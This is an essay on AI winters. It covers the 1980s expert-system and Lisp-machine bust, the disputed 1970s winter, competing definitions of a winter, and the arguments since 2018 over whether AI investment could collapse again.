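# The claim that another AI winter cannot happen, and its critics

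## What counts as an AI winter

An AI winter is a long period in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it fall sharply across the field. Historians agree that one began in the late 1980s but disagree about an earlier one in the 1970s. Since 2018, some researchers, company founders and commentators have argued that another cannot happen, because AI now earns too much money, has too many users and improves too steadily for its backers to abandon it. Critics reply that the revenue does not cover the costs, that the main method of improving AI systems has limits, and that business adoption is shallow.

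Some of this disagreement is about evidence, but much of it is about the word "winter", which can mean a collapse in funding, a crash in share prices, a slowdown in research or a loss of public interest. In the past, some of these have happened without the others.

### The 1984 worst case

The best-known early use of the phrase "AI winter" comes from a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, whose transcript McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published as *The Dark Ages of AI*. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, opened by describing longer-serving researchers' fear that inflated expectations would end in disaster. He then asked the audience to imagine the field five years later.

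In his scenario, the Strategic Computing Initiative, a research programme of the US military's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), collapses because its self-driving vehicles do not work. Japan's Fifth Generation Project, a state-backed effort to build intelligent computers, also fails, and the Japanese government withdraws from computing. Every startup fails, and Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all the other large companies lose interest. Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects.

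McDermott said that some people already called this condition the "AI Winter", a play on nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. His wording suggests that he did not coin the term. An archived Wikipedia article, *AI winter*, dates the term to this meeting, while Nerlich (2025), in *AI winter and AI bubble*, traces talk of such a winter back to the 1970s. McDermott thought the scenario unlikely, even in a milder form.

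The panellists disagreed about how disappointment would lead to a loss of funding. Roger Schank, also of Yale, thought the press irrelevant and worried about big business. Large companies had staffed AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. When those groups underperformed, he expected company presidents to complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and the government to become disillusioned with AI too. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University doubted that unmet expectations lead people to withdraw support. He argued that a customer who gets a helpful program, but not the one he hoped for, becomes better informed and carries on.

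Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, expected a shake-out among machine makers and expert-system companies, and steady or rising government funding. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University foresaw an "AI dusk", in which the bubble shrinks a little and becomes less fragile. The shake-out had come by the end of the decade, as Ohlander expected, but he was wrong about his own agency, which had turned to other priorities.

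### The expert-system bust

An expert system is a program that applies rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. The most famous was XCON, which John McDermott designed for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large computer maker. DEC's customers ordered machines with many separate components, and XCON turned each order into a configuration the factory could build. Its first release contained 480 rules. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), the historian Thomas Haigh reports DEC's boast that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. *Putting Knowledge to Work*, a Time article of the period, gave $25 million a year for XCON alone. The related system may explain the gap, or the two figures may refer to different years.

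The rules needed constant upkeep. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, according to Haigh, who cites the DEC team's own retrospective, *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*. Savings of $40 million a year come to almost $680,000 for each maintainer, so by its own figures DEC probably came out well ahead, even though the expert systems market collapsed. Few other companies could do the same. Haigh writes that most customers struggled to build the skills to use the software, and found that a system meant to automate expertise required them to hire new experts. A shortage of AI specialists had meanwhile driven up wages.

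*AI: Expert Systems Pioneer Meeting* (2018), a Computer History Museum transcript, records several founders of the expert systems industry discussing its decline. Haigh, who attended, had expected to hear about companies with no real business, but found that most had served real customers and reached revenues of $10 million to $30 million. Brad Allen of Inference, one of the leading software firms, recalled taking in a million dollars a month almost as soon as his company shipped its product. He called that revenue an illusion because it all came from early adopters. Once they had finished experimenting, they decided that the software was too expensive or that they would build their own. Federal money had also distorted the firms' view of demand.

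Others at the meeting blamed different things. Doug Lenat, who had sat on Inference's advisory board, said the tools were so complicated that customers switched most of the features off. Paul Harmon, who had written a newsletter about the industry, thought demand for large expert systems never grew fast enough to keep the vendors alive. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of two of the companies, quoted the head of Fujitsu's laboratories as saying "it's too hard to get the knowledge." These people were explaining their own companies' decline from memory some thirty years later, and their accounts do not settle which cause mattered most. Allen's point about early adopters applies most widely, since it describes how a company can have paying customers and still lack a lasting market.

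The hardware business failed for a simpler reason. Several firms sold "Lisp machines", expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis, puts that market at $200 million in 1986, with 58% going to one company, Symbolics. Sun and other makers of general-purpose workstations then undercut the Lisp machine firms. The price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, and by 1987 nearly everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one. A smaller rival, Lisp Machines Inc., filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Symbolics followed in January 1993.

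Public funding fell as well. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle, the flagship of Strategic Computing, and its leadership moved on to high-performance computing. Haigh writes in *Between the Booms* (2024) that, in the years that followed, investors stopped backing AI startups, research grants became harder to win, and attendance at AI conferences dropped from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

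McDermott's scenario serves well as a checklist for this period.

| McDermott's condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| Government programmes fail | Largely met. DARPA dropped its vehicle, and the Fifth Generation Project missed some of its goals. DARPA's speech recognition work progressed well. |
| Every startup fails | Not met. Of the 13 firms in Phillips's closing list, three had gone bankrupt by 1999, and most survived in some form. |
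| Large companies lose interest | Partly met. Xerox closed its AI spin-off in 1989 and Texas Instruments stopped selling Lisp machines in 1991. Other companies kept rule-based systems running in-house. |
| Money dries up | Largely met in the United States. In South Korea, Haigh notes, AI funding rose steadily. |
| Researchers rename their projects | Met. Companies sold rule-based automation as "business logic", and neural network researchers preferred the label "machine learning". |

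Phillips picked the firms herself, and "survived in some form" is a generous standard because it includes companies that had become small divisions of other businesses. Even so, the list does not fit a field in which every startup failed. Haigh writes that by the end of the decade the AI apocalypse was unfolding just as McDermott had described. That is a fair description of the funding and the renaming, but it overstates what happened to the companies.

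### The disputed winter of the 1970s

Popular accounts add an earlier winter, from about 1974 to 1980. They usually begin it with the Lighthill report of 1973, a critical review of AI research that the mathematician James Lighthill wrote for Britain's Science Research Council. Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023) that this winter never took place.

Haigh's main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, when the winter was supposedly at its worst, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so the general growth of computing does not explain the rise. By then, one ACM member in eleven belonged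 to SIGART. Haigh adds that the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared steadily more often in books during the decade, and that the field's international conference in 1977 drew nearly 1,000 registrants.

Membership is a reasonable measure of how many people wanted to follow the field, because SIGART was the main channel for its news and research abstracts. But it doesn't track funding well. A curious engineer from another field counted as much as the head of a large laboratory, and a laboratory could lose half its budget without any member leaving. The figures are also weak evidence about Britain, where Lighthill's criticisms had their effect, because SIGART belonged to an American society. Haigh acknowledges that the best-funded laboratories may have suffered. He points out that their staff and graduates gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, and so shaped how the field remembers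 the decade.

AI funding has been cut before. Phillips reports that the Science Research Council reduced its support for AI after the Lighthill report and that Britain took ten years to recover. Agar (2020) notes in *What is science for?* that the report has long been reputed to be a major cause of the slowdown in British AI research. In the United States, according to Technology's Stories, a publication on the history of technology, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) began cutting AI funding at the start of the 1970s, after researchers had failed to keep their promises. Phillips places a decline later in the decade.

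Disappointment was only part of the cause. In 1973 Congress, uneasy about the military's influence over universities, barred ARPA from paying for research without a direct military purpose. According to Haigh, the Lighthill report's sponsors wanted grounds for withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh. Haigh considers the report's wider effect on international funding unproven.

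These accounts conflict less than they seem to. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, and most of that went to MIT and Stanford. Tighter funding there could hurt a few famous groups while the number of people working on AI, or interested in it, kept rising elsewhere. On this reading, the 1970s brought a partial loss of funding without a loss of interest, which falls short of a winter across the whole field. That leaves only one clear winter, both as a precedent for people who argue from history that winters recur and as a comparison for people who argue that conditions have changed.

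### Four events with one name

The archived Wikipedia article describes an AI winter as a chain reaction in which pessimism among researchers spreads to the press, funders make severe cuts, and serious research ends. This description combines several events and assumes that each causes the next, but historically they have been less closely linked.

A funding collapse occurs when governments, investors or companies stop paying for AI. Forecasters have used a measurable version, a fall of at least half in annual global AI investment, which can be called a funding winter. In 1984, McDermott and his colleagues feared a funding collapse, and most of them were thinking of public research money.

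A market crash is a large and lasting fall in the share prices or valuations of AI companies. It hurts shareholders first. Spending on AI may then fall if companies relied on selling shares or borrowing to fund it, but a company with other income can keep building even if its share price halves.

In a research slowdown, important results come less often. The years after 1987 are a surprisingly poor example. Haigh argues that AI research became more varied once the dominant approach lost its prestige. Judea Pearl published his main work on probabilistic reasoning in 1988, and IBM extended its statistical methods from speech recognition to translation in the late 1980s. In 1996, a Bell Labs neural network that could read handwritten digits went into commercial cheque-processing machines. Neural networks later became the basis of the present boom. Recognition lagged far behind the work, and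 no AI researcher received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for AI work in any year from 1995 to 2010.

A field can also be well funded and fashionable while its science declines, and Schank thought this was happening to AI in 1984. He told the panel that ARPA had more research money than researchers to spend it on, because startups and big companies were hiring them away. A former student had told him that doomsday had already arrived, since the conference had no content.

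Loss of public interest is the hardest of the four to measure. Haigh uses counts of phrases in a large collection of books, where mentions of "artificial intelligence" had fallen by 2010 to less than a third of their 1980s peak. These counts are good evidence that the label lost its appeal but weaker evidence that people gave up the techniques, because renaming lowers the counts even when the work continues. If a bank ran the same kind of rules in 1995 as in 1985 but had stopped calling them an expert system, the data would show a loss of interest in AI.

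The end of the dot-com boom shows that investment in a technology can collapse while people continue to adopt it. Investors poured money into internet companies during the late 1990s. Share prices and investment collapsed after March 2000, but people kept taking up the internet. Comparisons with AI had become common by 2025. Smith (2025), in *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop*, called the parallel "impossible to ignore", and Nerlich noted the standard rejoinder that the crash did not make the internet obsolete.

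*Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025), the last of Haigh's columns on the subject, gives the example of Cisco, which makes networking equipment. In March 2000 it was briefly the most valuable company in the world. By the time Haigh wrote, it no longer ranked among the top fifty, although its sales and profits were higher than they had been at the peak. Investors were right that the internet would need a great deal of Cisco's equipment, but they paid too much for the shares. American railways followed a similar course in the nineteenth century. European investors financed far more line than the traffic could support, and J.P. Morgan bought up the struggling companies cheaply in the 1880s, but the trains kept running.

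The internet, then, had a winter after 2000 if winters are measured by investment, but not if they are measured by use. Few people would call the following decade an "internet winter", which suggests that people expect a winter to involve turning away from the technology itself. Defining winters only by investment will therefore sometimes include periods that most people would not call winters.

### Winters and deliberate halts

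AI development could also slow because a government forbids the training of more powerful systems, or because developers agree to pause, out of concern that the technology is dangerous. Funders may still expect large returns during such a halt but be unable to spend, whereas in a winter they withdraw because they no longer expect enough in return.

The motives for banning AI are nearly opposite to those behind an AI winter, yet the investment figures could look the same, since a ban strict enough to matter might also cut annual spending by half. A ban would not vindicate those who think AI is overrated, because nobody bans something for being useless. The claim that a winter cannot happen is about demand and confidence, and does not cover what legislators may do. Real cases can involve both political restriction and disappointment. The 1973 restriction on ARPA was a political decision about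 the military's place in universities and did not rest on any finding that AI had failed, but it reduced funding at the same time as disappointment did.

### What "cannot happen" commits someone to

If a winter means McDermott's full worst case, in which every startup fails and no money remains for anything connected with AI, then the claim that it cannot happen is nearly trivial, because even the bust of the late 1980s, the worst period on record, did not go that far. The claim is also nearly trivial if a winter requires the end of serious research. Haigh has found no sign that universities stopped teaching AI in the 1990s or that established professors left the field in large numbers.

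If a winter means a market crash, the claim becomes very bold. It would mean that AI shares cannot crash as railway and internet shares did, although both of those technologies turned out to be as important as their backers had hoped. Haigh expects investors to be disappointed even if AI lives up to its promise.

The claim that a funding winter cannot happen falls between these, though nearer the bold end. Investment might halve because the technology disappoints, but also because of a recession, because lenders become more cautious, or because companies have already built what they need for the next few years. Ruling all of this out requires a claim about credit and business cycles as well as about AI, and evidence that the systems are useful supports only part of that claim.

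Saying that another AI winter "cannot" happen is also a stronger claim than saying that one is unlikely, and it needs much more evidence. People in the dispute sometimes argue that a winter is unlikely and then conclude that it is impossible. McDermott judged even a mild winter unlikely three years before one began, though that does not make low estimates wrong today.

The source of AI funding has changed since then, which makes the definitions diverge further. Haigh contrasts twentieth-century AI, which governments funded and which seldom left the laboratory, with twenty-first-century AI, which investors fund and large technology companies have built into their products. So many people now use AI that a general loss of interest is harder to imagine than it was in 1987. But because AI now relies on investors, the pace of spending depends on share prices and borrowing costs, as it never did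 under DARPA contracts. Someone could reasonably believe both that AI use will keep growing for decades and that investment in AI will at some point fall by half.

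## The arguments for and against another winter since 2018

Andrew Ng, who had led AI research groups at Google and Baidu, gave an early version of the optimists' view at a dinner for technology executives in February 2017. He said that many industries go through "winter, winter, winter, and then an eternal spring", according to an attendee's notes, steve.blog's *WSJ CIO Dinner on AI* (2017). The remark includes no reason to think that AI has had its last winter, but people in the industry began to give reasons in 2018, after critics predicted that the current boom would end as earlier ones had.

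The two sides at first disagreed about whether the technology worked well enough. They now disagree mainly about money, because language models (programs that learn to produce text by predicting the next word) have become popular products.

### The critics' case from technical failure

The early critics targeted deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, argued that such networks do well on cases close to their training data and fail on those further away. In his experiments in the 1990s, networks trained only on even numbers could not copy odd ones, however many layers he added.

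Companies had promised products that would have to cope with unfamiliar cases. Facebook launched M, a general-purpose assistant, in August 2015 and later cut it back to a few tasks such as calendar entries. If driverless cars disappointed as well, Marcus wrote, the whole field could face a sharp downturn in popularity and funding. He granted that AI had vastly more practical uses than in the 1970s. He worried less about a winter than about researchers continuing to explore one limited kind of model because it gave quick results, which could happen even while funding was at a record high.

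Four months later, Filip Piekniewski, who was working on a rival approach to machine vision, predicted unconditionally that another winter was coming. Piekniewski (2018), in *AI winter is well on its way*, used a chart OpenAI had published of the computing power used by leading AI projects, but drew the opposite conclusion from it. In his reading, image recognition had largely stopped improving once systems used about 100 times as much computing power as AlexNet, the image recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Projects that used far more, such as DeepMind's game-playing AlphaGo Zero, could get enough training data only by simulating games, and few real tasks allow that.

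Piekniewski's main example was self-driving cars. California's records showed that Nvidia's test car could not go ten miles without a human taking over, and an Uber car had just killed a pedestrian in Arizona. He also saw a sign of cooling enthusiasm in Ng's tweets, which had dropped from 0.8 a day in 2016 to 0.26 a day in the first months of 2018, though this is weak evidence about anyone else's enthusiasm. He compared a winter to a stock market crash, which is almost certain to come at some point but which nobody can time, and said he had no idea how deep it would be.

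The argument that Marcus and Piekniewski share runs as follows.

1. Investors and companies fund AI because they expect certain products, above all self-driving cars.
2. Deep learning cannot deliver those products, and more computing power will not change this.
3. When the best-known products fail, funders withdraw from the whole field.
4. Therefore a winter is coming.

The conclusion follows if all three premises hold, but neither author does much to defend the third, which requires losses on self-driving cars to frighten the people who pay for translation, advertising and speech recognition. At the 1984 panel, Roger Schank feared that disappointment would spread in this way, and John McDermott doubted it. The deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun has blamed past winters on people who claimed things they could not deliver, as Cummins reported in *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period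 for artificial intelligence*. Broken promises may well cause a winter when one agency pays for most of a field, but the effect is less certain when many funders want different things.

Piekniewski's prediction is also almost impossible to refute, because it has no date and no stated severity. Twenty years of growth followed by a mild decline would fit it.

### The case from history

Other critics relied more on the record of past booms than on any particular defect. In *AI and Its New Winter* (2020), Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote that another winter was on its way. He observed that seasonal metaphors are cyclical, so anyone who says that AI survived a winter should expect another, but a metaphor cannot show that funding moves in cycles. His better reason is that people have always hoped for, or feared, something that does everything for them, and this keeps producing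 fantasies about AI that end in disappointment.

Floridi predicted a mild winter, in which business and the media calm down, investment becomes "more discerning" and journalists find another subject. Investors can become more discerning while investing more, so someone who thinks AI funding cannot collapse could accept everything he predicted.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a harsher cycle. Apparent breakthroughs lead researchers to promise rapid progress, and governments and companies fund them. Then progress stalls, and the enthusiasm, funding and jobs dry up. Mitchell opens with the self-driving cars that were predicted for 2020, alongside Drew McDermott's 1984 warning. She wants to explain why researchers keep overestimating what they have achieved, which doesn't require a forecast. Using the cycle to forecast another winter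 would depend on how many past cycles there were, and if Haigh is right about the 1970s, there has been only one clear case.

### The industry's first replies

One of the first replies to Piekniewski, by someone who worked at Talla, a start-up that sold AI software to companies, appeared on the technology site HackerNoon in 2018. It accepted that exciting research news had become rarer, but argued that this was because AI was moving out of laboratories and into products, where the problems are hard but too dull to make headlines. For example, Talla's engineers found that a model that answered questions well on test data always gave an answer, even when it had no good one, so they had to train it to stay silent in those cases.

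The author also described how Talla's customers had changed. Two years earlier, no company had a budget for AI. A year later, a few had money for prototypes and paid trials, and by 2018 the more adventurous ones had regular budgets and projects. The author thought that it would take another five to seven years for all large companies to learn enough to buy AI and use it well, and that in the meantime the field would alternate between periods of new research and periods of applying it.

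1. Earlier winters happened because AI hardly ever got out of the laboratory.
2. AI is now getting out of the laboratory and into products.
3. Research seems to be slowing only because people are busy with this work.
4. Therefore no winter is coming.

This conclusion does not follow, because winters could have causes other than the one removed. The first premise also fits badly with expert systems, which earned money before their market collapsed. The third premise makes the dispute harder to settle. Piekniewski expected research to slow down because deep learning had run out of ideas, while the HackerNoon author expected a slowdown because deep learning was succeeding, so a slowdown would not show which of them was right. The growing budgets are relevant evidence, but they came from the most adventurous customers, as did the 1980s revenue that Brad Allen called an illusion.

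DeepLearning.AI, the education company Ng founded, gave a more careful answer in *AI Winter Sets In*, a Halloween 2019 article about fears for the field. The article argued that AI now brought in enough revenue to sustain investment, and that research depended less than ever on governments and institutions. Venture capital funds had put $9.3 billion into AI start-ups in 2018, over 70% more than the year before. The article concluded only that there was "little sign" of a winter, and it listed what could cause one: a severe shortfall in earnings at the major AI companies, ethical lapses, or known weaknesses of deep learning discrediting the whole field.

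The point about governments addresses one historical cause of AI winters, a British research council or DARPA losing patience, but it leaves open whether investors are more patient. The article's own example also raises doubt about revenue. DeepMind had cost its parent company, Alphabet, $570 million as of 2018. Alphabet could afford that because of its advertising business, so the example does not show that AI research can pay for itself.

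### The critics turn to revenue

In October 2022, critics could still doubt that deep learning was very useful outside a few settings. *Ten Years after ImageNet* (2022) called it a powerful tool for prediction when conditions stay the same, but added that AI had largely failed to predict the course of the COVID-19 pandemic and had not had the expected effect on health care. The paper asked whether a new winter was near. A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and there was much less reason to doubt that people would use such systems.

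Marcus had already begun to adapt his argument. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had found that language models improve at predicting text in a regular pattern as they grow and receive more data. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay in Nautilus magazine, Marcus objected that predicting words is not the same as understanding them. He also pointed out that these "scaling laws" are observed trends, which can end, as the long trend in computer chips had arguably begun to do. He concluded that if scaling did not produce safe self-driving cars, tens of billions of dollars would have been wasted.

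*The prospect of an AI winter* summarises a Twitter thread in which William Eden connected reliability to profit more directly. He argued that it is much harder to build a system that works 99.9% of the time than one that works 90% of the time, and that most of the valuable work needs the higher figure. He did not expect there to be enough additional computing power to close the gap, so he expected AI to be unprofitable.

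In August 2023 Marcus made revenue his main subject. In *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?*, he contrasted company valuations that assumed trillion-dollar markets with generative AI revenue rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions. He conceded that revenue could grow a thousandfold, but said investors should not assume it would. He also conceded that programmers would keep using the tools because they know how to find and fix the errors, but he expected others to lose heart over "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact. *Is this the moment when the Generative AI bubble finally deflates?*, his later summary of his position, dates his technical criticism to the time of GPT-2, an OpenAI model of 2019, and his economic criticism to these essays.

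The newer argument has more steps.

1. Language models make errors that their developers do not know how to remove.
2. Most customers will pay little for a system that makes such errors.
3. Revenue will therefore stay far below what valuations and spending assume.
4. When investors recognise this, they will stop supplying the money.
5. Therefore investment in AI will collapse.

By June 2026 Marcus had a second argument for the third step. *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026) reports on an article he wrote for the Financial Times. The hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies that build most AI data centres, were on course to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. Marcus argued that AI companies sell nearly the same product, so they have to cut prices while their costs stay high. American customers were also turning to cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download.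 He compared the business to airlines, which have small margins, fierce competition and expensive equipment from outside suppliers.

Marcus connects the argument from competition to unreliability, since he thinks a company that solved hallucinations would have an advantage over its rivals. But the argument does not depend on that connection. If every developer solved hallucinations in the same month, customers would get a much better product and competition could still take away the profit. A critic who accepts that AI has become reliable can therefore still predict poor returns, which was not possible with the arguments of 2018.

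The people who worry about a winter have changed too. Fortune's *What previous AI winters can tell investors and executives* (2025) reported that by September 2025 the latest talk of one came from investors who thought AI companies were overvalued.

### The advocates stop relying on progress

In 2019 DeepLearning.AI reassured its readers that new research was addressing deep learning's weaknesses. Ng's argument in January 2024 did not depend on such research. At CES, a large technology trade show, an interviewer asked him and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University whether generative AI would crash as cryptocurrency had. According to Tech Brew (2024), Ng answered that there were plenty of uses to build businesses on "even if AI makes no technological progress", although he expected progress. Li said the technology was here to stay.

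Carlos Fenollosa, who writes a blog about science and computing, used this to argue that a winter is "pretty much impossible". In *The end of the winters*, Fenollosa (2025) accepted that AI companies were overvalued. He borrowed a friend's comparison of the boom to the American railway bubble, which left useful track behind. He added that a drop in demand for AI chips might help ordinary buyers by lowering prices.

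1. Earlier winters came when promises failed and left researchers with mostly useless models.
2. Today's models are useful, and will stay useful for decades even if they never improve.
3. If capital dried up, researchers would still make progress with smaller and more efficient models.
4. A winter of the old kind requires that the technology be useless or that progress freeze.
5. Therefore a winter of the old kind is pretty much impossible.

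Fenollosa's conclusion depends on a fourth premise he does not state, that a halt to investment is not enough to make a winter. He describes past winters as a sharp halt to investment, along with ruined companies and frozen progress, and allows that capital could dry up again. Without the fourth premise, he would have conceded that another winter can happen. He calls this outcome an "AI autumn", a name he says fits the likely future better.

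With the fourth premise, his argument is valid, but it supports a narrower claim than its title suggests. It gives a reason to think that people will not abandon AI, but not that they will keep spending on it at the present rate.

### Whether lasting use implies lasting investment

Investment in AI can fall even if use does not, because investment pays mostly for growth. Suppose that customers need 100 units of computing capacity this year and 150 next year, and that a fifth of the equipment wears out annually. Companies must build 70 units, 50 to meet the new demand and 20 to replace old machines. If demand then stays at 150 units, they need to build only 30 replacements the following year. Investment has dropped by 57%, enough for a funding winter, while use of AI has not fallen. Economists call this the accelerator effect. The numbers are invented, but the internet followed a similar pattern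 after 2000.

Fenollosa's second premise makes this problem worse. Part of the money in AI goes into training better models. In the case he offers as reassurance, models are certain never to improve, so developers would have no reason to keep spending that money. Existing models would keep their value, but companies that had raised money to build better ones would be in trouble.

An anonymous and undated essay, nullward's *Why an AI winter is mathematically impossible this time*, argues that AI investment cannot collapse until AI revenue does, and that revenue is safe because companies have made AI part of their daily operations. The first claim is true only if revenue pays for the investment. Suppose AI companies spend $100 billion a year, with $20 billion coming from AI customers and $80 billion from investors, lenders and other lines of business. If the $80 billion falls to $30 billion,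 total spending halves, even though customers pay as much as before.

nullward adds that no company can afford to give up AI while its competitors keep it. This is a plausible reason for a bank to go on using AI tools. It is a weaker reason for anyone to build another data centre, since builders can compete only with money they are able to raise. The essay also points to data centres worth more than $100 billion already under construction. A finished data centre gives its owner a reason to run it, but when there is spare capacity, new ones become less attractive. In spite of its title, the essay contains no mathematics.

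Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, do offer a mathematical model, and it shows how a growing market can still produce busts. For each technology, the model tracks supply (x), demand (y), investment (z) and the capacity of the market (u), which is the highest level that demand can reach. The rates of change of the first three are:

- supply: bz − dx
- demand: ry(1 − y/u) − αxy
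- investment: αxy − cz

Investment creates supply at rate b, and supply wears out at rate d. Demand grows at rate r towards the market's capacity, u, and shrinks as supply satisfies it. Sales, written as αxy, attract new investment, while old investment fades at rate c. Capacity grows when demand for related technologies is higher, at a speed set by σ, and can never shrink.

With α and σ both at 0.001, the simulated market overshoots a little and then settles down. When Roman and Bertolotti raise σ to 0.005, so that growth spreads faster between technologies, the market goes through irregular booms and busts, most of them larger than the one before, until demand collapses to zero. The market's capacity keeps growing throughout, which adds to the instability because demand recovers quickly after each bust and attracts another rush of investment.

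The model shows that a growing potential market does not guarantee steady investment. It cannot test nullward's main premise, that investors will not leave while sales hold up, because its investment equation assumes that new investment comes only from sales. The model also assumes that buying removes demand for a while, as a meal removes hunger, which may not be true of a company that pays for an AI service every month. Roman and Bertolotti chose their numbers to illustrate the possible patterns and did not fit them to the AI industry. They write that busts are not inevitable.

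### Whether a revenue gap implies a collapse

The critics' argument has a similar weakness. Companies that build railways, factories or data centres always spend before they earn, so a gap between this year's revenue and this year's spending is normal. The critics' argument therefore depends on a forecast that future revenue will be too low to satisfy investors.

Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, distinguishes three ways a boom can end. In "disillusionment", expectations fail, companies shut down their trials and research money disappears, as happened with expert systems. In "realism", the bubble deflates slowly while people learn what the technology is good for and build it into larger systems. In "explosion", the technology fulfils its promise and justifies the boom. A correct forecast of a lasting revenue shortfall would rule out only explosion. Of the other two outcomes,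 Senator thinks realism is far more likely.

In *The AI bubble is all over now baby*, Marcus predicted that the bubble would probably collapse in 2026, but he could not say whether suddenly or gradually. He added that language models "will continue to exist". In another post, he described two ways a collapse could happen, through investors' psychology or through unpaid bills. Unpaid bills are more likely to cause a sudden collapse, because a lender can demand repayment on a fixed date, while a disappointed shareholder can wait.

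If investment fell by 15% a year, it would halve in a little over four years without a sharp drop in any month. Senator would call that slow decline realism, but it could also count as a funding winter, depending on whether the definition sets a time limit.

The comparison with airlines supports a prediction of low profits better than a prediction of a winter, in which spending would stop. Airlines have given their investors poor returns for decades, but they have kept buying aircraft.

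The same is true of Marcus's answer to the railway comparison. He points out that railway track stays useful for decades, while most chips lose their value as better ones appear. This makes the investment riskier. But equipment that wears out faster also needs replacing sooner. In the example above, if a third of the machines wore out each year instead of a fifth, investment would fall by 40% when growth stopped, rather than 57%. Short-lived chips are bad for profits, but they make spending on AI steadier as long as people keep using it.

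### "Impossible" and "unlikely"

Only Fenollosa and nullward say that a winter is impossible, and Fenollosa softens it with "pretty much". The better-known advocates claim less. Ng's "eternal spring" comes closest, but it was a remark at a dinner, and in 2024 he said only that the fundamentals of the business were stronger than ever. Li's statement that AI is here to stay is about its use. Steve Hall, the chief AI officer of the advisory firm ISG, told Fortune (2025) that a winter was a remote possibility and that AI was in "early spring". In *Will There Be Another Artificial Intelligence Winter?*, the research firm Emerj answers "Probably Not".

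nullward gets from the weaker claim to the stronger one by adding reasons together. The essay lists seven obstacles to a winter, among them revenue, competition and the spread of talent, and states that each makes a winter unlikely and all seven make it impossible. Several independent obstacles can make an event very unlikely, but they cannot bring its probability to zero. These seven are not independent either. A credit crisis could cut customers' budgets, halt construction and put start-ups out of business in the same year.

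Some critics are as certain as the people they criticize. Marcus writes that the economics of language models do not make sense "and never will", which rules out any future fall in costs or rise in reliability large enough to change that. Roman and Bertolotti's position is easier to defend because they only describe conditions that make a winter more likely.

### Facts and definitions

Some of the premises are claims about the world that evidence could support or refute. Others only fix what the word "winter" covers.

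| Premise | Who relies on it | Fact or definition |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays useful even if it stops improving | Ng, in Tech Brew; Fenollosa | Fact |
| Progress could continue with little capital | Fenollosa | Fact |
| Investment cannot fall until revenue does | nullward | Fact about who pays, presented as logic |
| Corrections and plateaus are not winters | nullward | Definition |
| More computing power brings shrinking gains | Piekniewski; Marcus, in Nautilus | Fact |
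| Unreliable systems cannot earn enough | Marcus | Fact |
| Failure in one product scares off funders of the whole field | Marcus; Piekniewski | Fact about investors |
| Cooler hype and choosier investors make a winter | Floridi | Definition |

Whether some downturns count as AI winters depends on the definition. nullward requires funding cuts of more than 80% that last for years, and says, without giving a source, that previous winters met this threshold. At the other extreme, Marcus (2024), in *First sign of GenAI Winter?*, applied the label to a reported drop in generative AI seed funding, the first money that investors put into new companies. Seed funding can fall while total investment rises, for instance if investors prefer a few large companies to many new ones.

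Suppose that AI shares crash, investment falls by 40% over two years, and newspapers lose interest, but people go on using chatbots every day. Floridi could say that his winter had arrived, while Fenollosa would call it an autumn and nullward would call it a correction. All three could agree on the facts and still use different names for them. The fall in investment would be slightly too small to count as a funding winter.

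## How forecasts and bets about a winter have turned out

Most people who predict an AI winter, or rule one out, give no date or threshold, so their predictions can't be checked. A few have been more precise, and enough time has passed to judge some of their predictions. No winter has come since 2018, so nobody has yet lost by betting against one. People who expected progress or revenue to falter have mostly been wrong.

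### Piekniewski's prediction after eight years

Piekniewski set no deadline in May 2018, but he wrote that the winter was coming "perhaps sooner rather than later". A wait of eight years is hard to reconcile with "sooner". His post also contained narrower claims, which are easier to assess.

He was right about self-driving cars for several years. In late October 2018, his post *AI winter - update* reported several setbacks in the field. Elon Musk had promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by that summer, then said in August that the trip was no longer a priority. In October Tesla stopped offering its "full self-driving" option to buyers. Press reports described test cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, struggling to merge onto freeways and turn left. A source at General Motors told Reuters that "nothing is on schedule" in the company's driverless car project.

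The disappointment did not spread to other kinds of AI, though. Piekniewski's argument depended on the failure of one famous product scaring funders of other kinds of AI, and self-driving cars were a fair test of that assumption. Even the companies building the cars kept raising money for a time, reportedly more than $12 billion in 2021, which was above the yearly average for the previous decade.

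Piekniewski thought large technology companies were losing interest in deep learning, on which they went on to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. His early signs were Yann LeCun's move from head of research to chief scientist at Facebook, and other researchers' meetings with Canadian and French officials. He also doubted that a network a thousand times the size of AlexNet would be much better. He may have been right about image recognition, but language models kept improving as they grew.

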